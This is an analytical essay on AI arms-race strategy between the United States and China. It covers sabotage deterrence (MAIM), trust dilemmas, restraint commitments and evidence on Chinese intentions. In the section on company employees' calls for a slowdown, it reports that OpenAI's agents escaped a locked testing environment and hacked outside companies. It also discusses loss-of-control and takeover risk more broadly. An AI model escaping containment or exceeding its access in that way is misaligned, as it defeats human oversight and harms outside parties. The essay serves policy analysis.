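MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, when it knows what has happened, but a state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes, on whatever intelligence it has. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In Fearon's terms, it is closer to preventive attack, because the target is growing stronger and may have no plan to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably reject the distinction, because they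 see a bid for total dominance as close to an act of war and sabotage as self-defence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models how the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike. A first strike disarms the enemy with probability *π* and wins a prize worth *V*. The attacker loses *I* by striking, whatever the outcome, and a further *D* if the strike fails and the enemy retaliates. Waiting is safe and worth about zero, so striking is better than waiting only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With illustrative values of *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and *π* = 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. The required prize grows without limit as the chance of success approaches zero.

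In the model, the race to AGI has no similar restraint, because a country that waits gets almost nothing if the leader succeeds and still suffers the disaster if the leader's AI escapes control.

MAIM is meant to restore the brake, and the same formula gives a rough idea of its strength. Let *π* now be the chance that a project survives sabotage, and let *D* be the cost of sabotage beyond the money already spent. If sabotage damages only the project, *D* is close to zero, and the prize needed to justify starting falls to *I*/*π*. A project that costs 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of surviving is then worth starting for any prize above 100, and permanent supremacy would surely be worth more than ten times the cost of the project. This assumes that a state which holds back is safe; if it isn't, the incentive to start is even stronger. To deter a determined government, sabotage must therefore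 either be almost certain to work or do far more damage than the loss of the project.

Sabotage has a real chance of failing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to superintelligence development, reviews the options in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably hit only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Chips of different makes, in buildings run by different companies, would be even harder to destroy together, and an operator who noticed an attack could switch off the power.

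Nuclear deterrence succeeds as long as nobody uses the weapons, but a saboteur would have to attack repeatedly, because sabotage mostly delays the target, which learns from each attack. In war games about superintelligence, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams covertly sabotage each other while both kept advancing, though more slowly. Even unrestricted cyberwar or physical strikes did not stop AI development in any game he had seen. He admits that this is a small sample, and people in a game may be more willing to carry on than a government whose data centres are actually being destroyed.

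Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the nuclear comparison, which they say they drew for teaching purposes. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so the victim has little need to prove who attacked, and that MAD has worked for decades although its assumptions, such as perfectly rational leaders, never quite held. They add that MAIM only has to last "some years", until states can move to something they can verify. They are right about attribution, since a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start, whoever causes the failure. But the problem of delay would exist even without the nuclear comparison, because even a few years might require many rounds of sabotage, and each round is another chance for the conflict to spread.

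### What a deterrent needs

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line. The deterring state must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and to tell the rival beforehand where the line is. It needs the means to respond and the will to use them, and the rival must believe it has both. The expected harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. The rival must also respond to harms and benefits, though it needn't be perfectly rational.

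He sees the most problems with the red line. A recursion comes very late, when a rival may already be close to a decisive weapon. AI also takes over research gradually, so a government can add a little automation at a time without ever doing anything that would obviously justify an attack. Its rivals have to judge this from outside, and the difficulty of doing so is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a model considerably after its training ends.

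Hendrycks regards thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research as a usable red line, because such an effort would take months and foreign intelligence could detect it. He and Khoja write that, in most projections, such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, rivals would have almost no time to respond.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Courts enforce laws that contain words like "reasonable". Governments could start with a vague threat and make it clearer through regular talks. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a precise threshold, but everybody would know if a national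 blackout had happened. Two governments could look at the same AI company and disagree in good faith about whether a recursion had begun, and talks about definitions would not settle what was happening inside the company.

Inspections could settle it, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand them. That threat is believable only if a state knows when its rival crosses the line, which may itself require inspections. Abecassis thinks states could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unconnected with AI. This would replace deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, with deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Threats of punishment are usually more likely to escalate.

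Punishment would also make up for the weakness of sabotage as a threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a country loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The racing state would have to divert money into protecting its project, and it might choose less risky methods than a recursion. If it kept refusing to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended. Slowing a rival and learning about it are real benefits, but they fall short of deterrence. Abecassis himself offers a better argument for MAIM: leaders are often averse to risk. A high chance of losing an enormous investment and starting a conflict might restrain them even when the expected value favoured going ahead.

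The seven conditions do not include a promise that restraint will be rewarded. Abecassis mentions assurances and shared benefits only at the end, as a subject for further research, but they seem at least as important as the seven conditions. The threat of sabotage would give Beijing no reason to hold back if it believed that Washington would sabotage its projects anyway, or would race ahead once Beijing held back. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, a RAND expert whose study of deterrence Abecassis drew on, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

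### Is it already the situation?

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that states do not get to choose whether to have MAIM. They argue that the dangers critics blame on the proposal come from the race itself. Poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and panicky governments would tempt states to attack even if nobody had ever written about deterrence. Spies can watch foreign AI projects without a new doctrine, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Hendrycks and Khoja think the proposal only adds rules to a contest that would otherwise have none.

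This is persuasive about the temptation but less so about the restraint that is supposed to follow from it. If each side could already expect sabotage, some threats should be visible, but in April 2025 Abecassis asked why states were not using any, beyond export controls, to stop each other's AI progress. Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks it 70 percent likely that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to end China's status as a great power. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China will attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, although others doubt that a nuclear-armed state would take that risk. If both claims hold, he thinks it 60 percent likely that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these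 come to about 25 percent, which is far too low to call the outcome a default. The figures are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that the last claim affects the second, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

Delaney thinks that whether governments should want such a standoff depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. The answer affects policy now, because the US government cannot fully pursue both a race and MAIM. Somebody who wants America to race would fortify data centres, spread training over many sites and promise severe retaliation for sabotage, while a supporter of MAIM would keep data centres exposed and try to make the Chinese government more worried about superintelligence.

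Critics of the case for deterrence should still address the version in the September 2025 reply. AI development has since moved closer to the red line, because AI now does more of the work of building its successors. People still take part in that research, but this is the gradual approach to the red line that Abecassis warned about, and it has not prompted any publicly known sabotage.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in large data centres. Foreign governments can monitor these far more easily than a change in how a company does its research, and an attacker would have more time to act. But countries would give up, or at least postpone, much of what advanced AI could do for them. His institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had made a similar proposal in TIME in 2023 for a moratorium on frontier AI whose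 members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Hendrycks and Khoja would prefer that the threat of sabotage come first and lead to an agreement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. They also think governments will not build inspection systems without a pressing reason, which fear of sabotage might provide. They do not claim that this would settle everything, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that sets out the strategy, calls superintelligence a "wicked problem" with no final formula for solving it.

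## The case for holding back, together or alone

Some advocates of restraint want states and companies to slow down by agreement. Others propose steps a country can take without a treaty, such as promising not to use a future advantage against its rivals. An agreement needs a way to detect cheating, while a country that keeps advancing has to convince others that it will behave well once nobody can stop it.

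### A race that defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs of people who want to race: superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, and governments know this and care above all about their own survival. The paper doesn't defend these assumptions, but argues that anyone who accepts them should be afraid of racing.

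A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack before that happens, perhaps by hacking or with conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. The country leading the AI race is safe from such an attack only if the rival doesn't understand what is coming, can't see it, or expects to win the race. A rival that doesn't understand isn't racing, so the leader doesn't need to hurry. Hiding the project is unlikely to work because it needs enormous data centres. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety. Better security doesn't help much either, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack.

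Even if the leader avoids a war, it could lose control of its AI, and an AI able to overwhelm every foreign army could also overwhelm its owner's. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they think it is more likely if, as the racers assume, one country can gain a decisive advantage before others catch up. For that to happen, AI would have to improve extremely fast, and researchers would have very little time to adapt their methods of control to each new system.

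Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the American democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman think an AI would have to refuse them too. Deciding which principles it should put above its operators' instructions takes time and public debate, which a secret race doesn't allow.

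They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only out of fear. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever *q* is above 1/9 (about 11 percent).

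That threshold is very low, and it depends on the invented payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

Another of their examples is less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would do so too. The example leaves out the risks of war and dictatorship, and including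 them reduces the confidence required. If racing carried a total risk of 40 percent, 60 percent confidence in China would be enough. An agreement therefore requires less trust when governments think racing is more dangerous.

### If the assumptions are weaker

If AI improves gradually, Katzke and Futerman expect other states to keep up, so that no country gains a decisive advantage. A leader might still pull away slowly, but its rivals would see this coming and have longer to interfere. Most of the trap then disappears, along with the reason for an all-out race. The continuing competition that Anthropic describes would remain, and the trap gives a government little reason to hold back from it. Katzke and Futerman more or less accept this. They think a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and they consider arms control for AI as a whole unlikely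 to succeed.

The assumption about motives matters more. Katzke and Futerman model governments that want security but not dominance. A government that wants to dominate values winning alone more highly, and one that feels sure it can control superintelligence worries less about the risks of racing. Either attitude could turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The motto "Whoever wins AI wins" suggests a government that would prefer winning to a draw.

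A government only has to recognize the prize to start racing, but to stop, it must also recognize the three dangers and believe that its rival has recognized them. Leaders may not learn about the prize and the dangers at the same time.

Lastly, an agreement has to be verifiable. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often also reveal secrets that would help an enemy. Katzke and Futerman expected superintelligence to largely avoid this problem, because such a project would need the largest data centres and would have few links with the rest of the economy until it was finished. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because companies use AI both to serve customers and to speed up their own research, so an inspector could find ordinary business and the beginnings of superintelligence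 in the same building.

### A case that needs no decisive prize

Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but they don't assume that superintelligence would be decisive. They argue that a country that races could lose it or start a war, or that everybody could lose control of AI.

They are less worried than Katzke and Futerman about a deliberate attack on a leading project. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. An obvious intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improved itself, could change their minds. But a race could also cause a war in other ways. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that is falling behind might let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.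 Secret cyberattacks could leave a government confident in forces that its enemy had already compromised.

Someone who doubts that advanced AI would give a country a decisive advantage can reject the argument of "The Manhattan Trap", but would still have a reason for restraint, because ordinary military AI could make a crisis more dangerous. The risk of losing control also sets this race apart from the nuclear arms race, since nuclear weapons could not take power from the countries that built them.

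Rendall and colleagues have doubts about a formal halt, too. States may not accept the monitoring it requires, and in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think it may be more feasible to steer development towards technologies that favour defenders, and to work together on safety even if other cooperation fails.

A country could also share its safety research. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans, and so would a Chinese loss of control over superintelligence. A single country that found a way to control superintelligence could therefore protect itself by publishing the method. But unlike a lock, which doesn't make a warhead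 more powerful, a method that makes AI reliably obedient also makes it more useful to an army.

### Calls from inside the companies

On July 28, 2026, many employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for the means to slow frontier AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By that evening, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both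 endorsed the statement.

It warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but does not call for a slowdown. It asks for these tools in advance because competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

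This sounds closer to the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline than to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Seeing that competitors have slowed down may be enough for companies in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by speeding up, so somebody has to enforce the rules. The statement fits both, since it calls for technical tools and governance.

Critics found it too weak or too vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared AI to a bridge. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of destroying civilisation, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately. The think tank IFP complained that "pacing" could refer to many different policies, and proposed a conditional version in which the government would identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds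 for them. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or new uses for existing AI. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP also wants stricter chip controls to give the United States more time, so it combines restraint with part of the case for keeping a lead.

On September 12 Amodei went beyond the statement and called for the slowdown itself. He had become convinced "over the last few months" that one was needed, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). In his essay he asked for independent auditors to check companies' safety standards and for global cooperation on rules. He also warned that rogue agents acting in large numbers might control the internet within six months (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown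 of AI development amid safety concerns*). A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on social media that development should slow down. That is striking from direct competitors, but their posts aren't binding, so a company that slows down first can't be sure the others will follow. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

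The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July. Rendall and colleagues group Plan A with calls for international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium on frontier development, so it goes further than preparing an option to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo had guessed at the odds of several possible futures while working on Plan A. After the employees' statement, he became substantially more optimistic that people would choose one of the wiser ones.

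### Restraint without a treaty

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, roughly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues propose. He doesn't expect either country to rely on the promise alone. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and accidents, and keep investing so that it never falls far behind. Above all, it would make itself less vulnerable by protecting its infrastructure, strengthening its cybersecurity and preparing people to cope with disruption. It would hide, disperse and defend its data centres too. Mazarr calls the result Resilient Equilibrium.

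He thinks deterrence by threat of sabotage reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it requires both sides to be ready to strike first. A country that knows it could survive an attack and hit back can wait to see what a rival's new AI does.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so no country would gain absolute power at a single moment. In February 2026 he predicted that serious misuse or loss-of-control incidents might begin within several months. The OpenAI breakout in July fits that prediction well. Amodei's report of drastically faster progress since the summer fits less well with Mazarr's expectation of gradual change. Mazarr also grants that crossing a single profound threshold could change how governments behave.

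His measures might also alarm the people they are meant to calm. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortifying AI projects because it can look like preparation for a breakout. Staying level is also hard when neither country can see the other's progress. Each would probably add a safety margin to its own effort, and the other would respond to it.

### Promising not to use an advantage

A promise not to attack rivals' AI projects does little to reassure a country that fears what its rival will do after winning the AI race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if it gained the power to do so. Under their proposal, the United States would give up the option of trampling in return for a lower risk of preventive war, without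 having to slow down or share its technology.

Although companies build the AI, the government makes the promise because foreign officials may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. Penalties that look enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Intentions can also change, which they call the type shift problem. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or a restrained president may become less restrained once nobody can resist.

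Governments usually make promises believable by attaching costs to them. The United States could spend money now, or commit to spending it later, as a sign of good faith. Patell and Guest show that neither would work here, because an aggressive government would do the same. It plans to dominate later, so it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a war now.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word, such as public disgrace, is better in theory. In the model, it works only if it is at least as large as the gain from trampling. Disgrace is probably smaller, because voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries can do little to a state that no longer needs them.

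Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that a government gets back, or keeps using, only if it behaves. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could destroy the chips. But the deposit has to be worth more than world domination, and a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take it back by force.

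Some smaller steps are possible now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could supervise secret weapons programmes and first strikes more closely. Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill that never passed defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might end within hours and involve no soldiers. Restraint measures can also backfire, since new limits on AI-designed weapons might persuade Beijing that such weapons were close.

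The most reassuring step would be to make trampling impossible. Developers might build AI that refuses to help with it, or the armed forces might rely on "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A switch could also automatically cut the power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. All of these need technology that doesn't exist yet. Users still find ways to make AI models do things their developers forbid. A rival would also need to know that no unrestricted models were hidden, and that no restricted model would help to build an unrestricted successor.

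The model also shows why a rival is least likely to hold back when it is most afraid. Suppose the rival would lose *c* in a preventive war and *V* if it were trampled. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above *c*/*V*. If it would lose 10 in a war and 100 by being trampled, it tolerates a risk of up to 10 percent. If it is also certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the United States won't want to trample it, now or later. Patell and Guest think this much reassurance would take a great deal of policy effort as well as technical breakthroughs.

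Suppose the rival sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then trample it. The total risk is 15 percent, and the rival attacks. If modest signals cut the chance of being trampled to 30 percent, the total risk falls to 7.5 percent and the rival waits. The figures are invented, but Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic than certainty. A rival that expected nuclear retaliation would tolerate even more risk before attacking, because it would lose far more than 10 in a war.

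### Uncertainty as a reason to cooperate

Uncertainty might be useful if it makes restraint easier. Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no government can be confident of winning, and that this will probably not change soon. Nobody knows what the next generation of AI will be able to do, or how new weapons will perform against an enemy that adapts. Automated research adds to the uncertainty because cheap experiments encourage researchers to try unfamiliar approaches. Governments also don't know what their rivals have already stolen or broken into. The Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had access to critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023.

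Drexler thinks losing this uncertainty would be dangerous. A nuclear power that became sure it was losing might do something desperate, such as setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to burn out data centres over hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. He is more confident about the long run, when he expects AI to make it possible to design and produce almost anything on a huge scale. Rivals could then gain more by sharing the benefits than by fighting over them. In the meantime, they could work together on verification, safety standards and defensive technology without giving up their military programmes, and cooperate more fully later.

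People who study war generally take a less favorable view of uncertainty than Drexler does. In Fearon's account, private information leads states to demand too much and to fight as a result. Drexler's argument that uncertainty about who would win encourages caution works for a government that recognizes how little it knows, but two equally ignorant governments could each feel sure of victory. He also accepts that sensible hedging by one side can look like aggression to the other. Secret development creates a lot of uncertainty about who would win, and also about what rivals intend, which encourages suspicion.

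### The advantage of cheating

Critics of an agreed slowdown mainly object that it rewards whoever cheats. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months of secret work could be decisive. Amodei himself once wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a cheater would face the same three dangers as any other racer: losing control of its AI, provoking an attack or destroying its own political system. A rational state would therefore cheat only if it suspected others of cheating, so inspections only need to keep that suspicion low enough. Satellites can spot the largest data centres, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could help with the rest. Katzke and Futerman don't think an agreement would need the airstrikes Yudkowsky suggested, because fear of the race might be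 enough to make states comply.

This works well against a cheater who acts out of fear, but poorly against one who expects to control superintelligence and to finish before anyone notices. The problem grows with the number of projects. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many actors decides the outcome for everyone. If ten projects could build superintelligence and each is independently 95 percent likely to keep an agreement, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60 percent. Two governments that controlled their own companies could reduce the number of promises needed from ten to two, but they would first have to know what those companies were doing.

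A country has less to gain from cheating when restraint doesn't depend on a treaty. Under Mazarr's proposal, both countries keep developing AI, so one that breaks its promise faces a prepared opponent. The promise Patell and Guest describe doesn't slow American research, so a rival can't use it to get ahead. But because both proposals let development continue, neither removes the pressure on developers to hurry.

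## The case that there is no race to superintelligence

Sceptics of the race accept that several American companies are trying to build superintelligence, but doubt that the Chinese government is. Some fear that American efforts to beat China will persuade it to start. Others doubt that being first by a few months would be worth much to either country.

### A belief that could make itself true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of a race between the United States and China towards a decisive strategic advantage is a fiction. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke set out their evidence on China in The Wire China the same year. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders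 had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government wanted AI to help the economy move beyond low-cost exports, so when Zhipu and DeepSeek produced strong models in 2024, it responded by pushing companies to use AI more. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI is between American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous because it could come true. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, attribute this danger to the security dilemma, in which each country would take the other's build-up as proof that the race was real. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma leads to the same result. If the United States needed to be more than 50 percent sure of China's restraint, a false report that lowered its confidence from 60 to 40 percent would start the race even if nothing had changed in China.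 China would then have good reason to lose confidence in American restraint too.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that this is happening. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". One Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. In September 2026, a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026) found in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that Chinese technologists mostly cheered him on. But Liu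 worried about rival companies and his own career, so his post is better evidence of a race between companies than between governments.

### Chan's alternative

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks the United States and China are making different bets on AI. His *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) describes Chinese developers competing on efficiency by getting more out of each chip, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely. They also compete on adoption, giving models away so that others will build on them, and on putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. The four biggest American data-centre companies, by contrast, had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

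Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to necessity, because export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power. China might behave this way even if it wanted to race, so its current approach doesn't show what it would do if it had more chips.

One of his details does suggest a choice. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would probably have taken every chip it could get. Limiting imports makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and wants to be self-sufficient.

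### Plans, money and chips

China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The government's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is mostly about spreading AI through industry, as is the passage of the five-year plan that Yang Jianlei (2026) quotes in *The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?*, an article in a Party journal. These documents direct officials and budgets, so they are good evidence of what the Chinese state is working on, but they can't rule out a secret programme, which no government would put in a published plan.

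A secret programme would still need computing power. As of May 2026, the Chinese government had made no concerted move to pool the country's chips, which a serious state effort would require, according to Transformer. This is stronger evidence that China isn't racing than the wording of a plan, because large data centres are hard to hide. But the American government hasn't pooled its country's chips either, and few people conclude from this that the United States isn't racing. If a Chinese company could reach superintelligence by itself, the state might not need to take over.

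Spending is better evidence of a developer's means than of its motives. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Yang admits China still depends on foreign suppliers for the best training chips. He hopes this pressure will free China from the Western "brute force" approach of piling up computing power and electricity. That hope could reflect a real preference or an attempt to make the best of a shortage.

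Chinese developers have done well despite the shortage. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth out of 189 models in one independent comparison, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou describes a fierce contest in which every major country wants to hold the high ground in AI. The ranking shows that Chinese companies can follow closely, but not that Beijing wants to reach superintelligence first. Americans who fear being overtaken may not make that distinction.

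### What Chinese developers want

The sceptics' case has weakened most on the aims of Chinese companies. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, comes across as devoted to building AGI in a leaked transcript of a closed-door meeting in May 2026. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea" (both quoted in *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs, 2026).

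Some of this is salesmanship, since Liang was speaking to investors and some of Chorzempa's evidence comes from earnings calls. Chinese developers may also mean something different by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence inside a data centre. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they might pursue human-level AI eagerly without expecting it to make anyone invincible.

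That may be changing too. In June 2026 Fudan University published a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026). And some Chinese executives want to speed up for reasons that have little to do with dominance. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the dangers Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026).

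### Xi's symphony and the *Qiushi* essay

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. Xinhua's *Let AI Keep Improving the Well-Being of All Humanity* (2026) connects the speech with the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Praising cooperation is easy for a government, and a country that is behind has the most to gain from sharing. Founding an organisation takes more effort, but this one exists to help poorer countries develop and use AI. Its founding is evidence that China wants influence and customers abroad, but it is almost no evidence of whether China would limit its own best models.

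An essay published on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is more surprising. *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

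The warning takes up only a sentence or so of a long essay. Qing Yuan writes much more about slow rule-making, the gap between rich and poor countries, and unnamed states that impose export controls. Qing Yuan calls for AI to stay under human control but not for anyone to slow down, and recommends that countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

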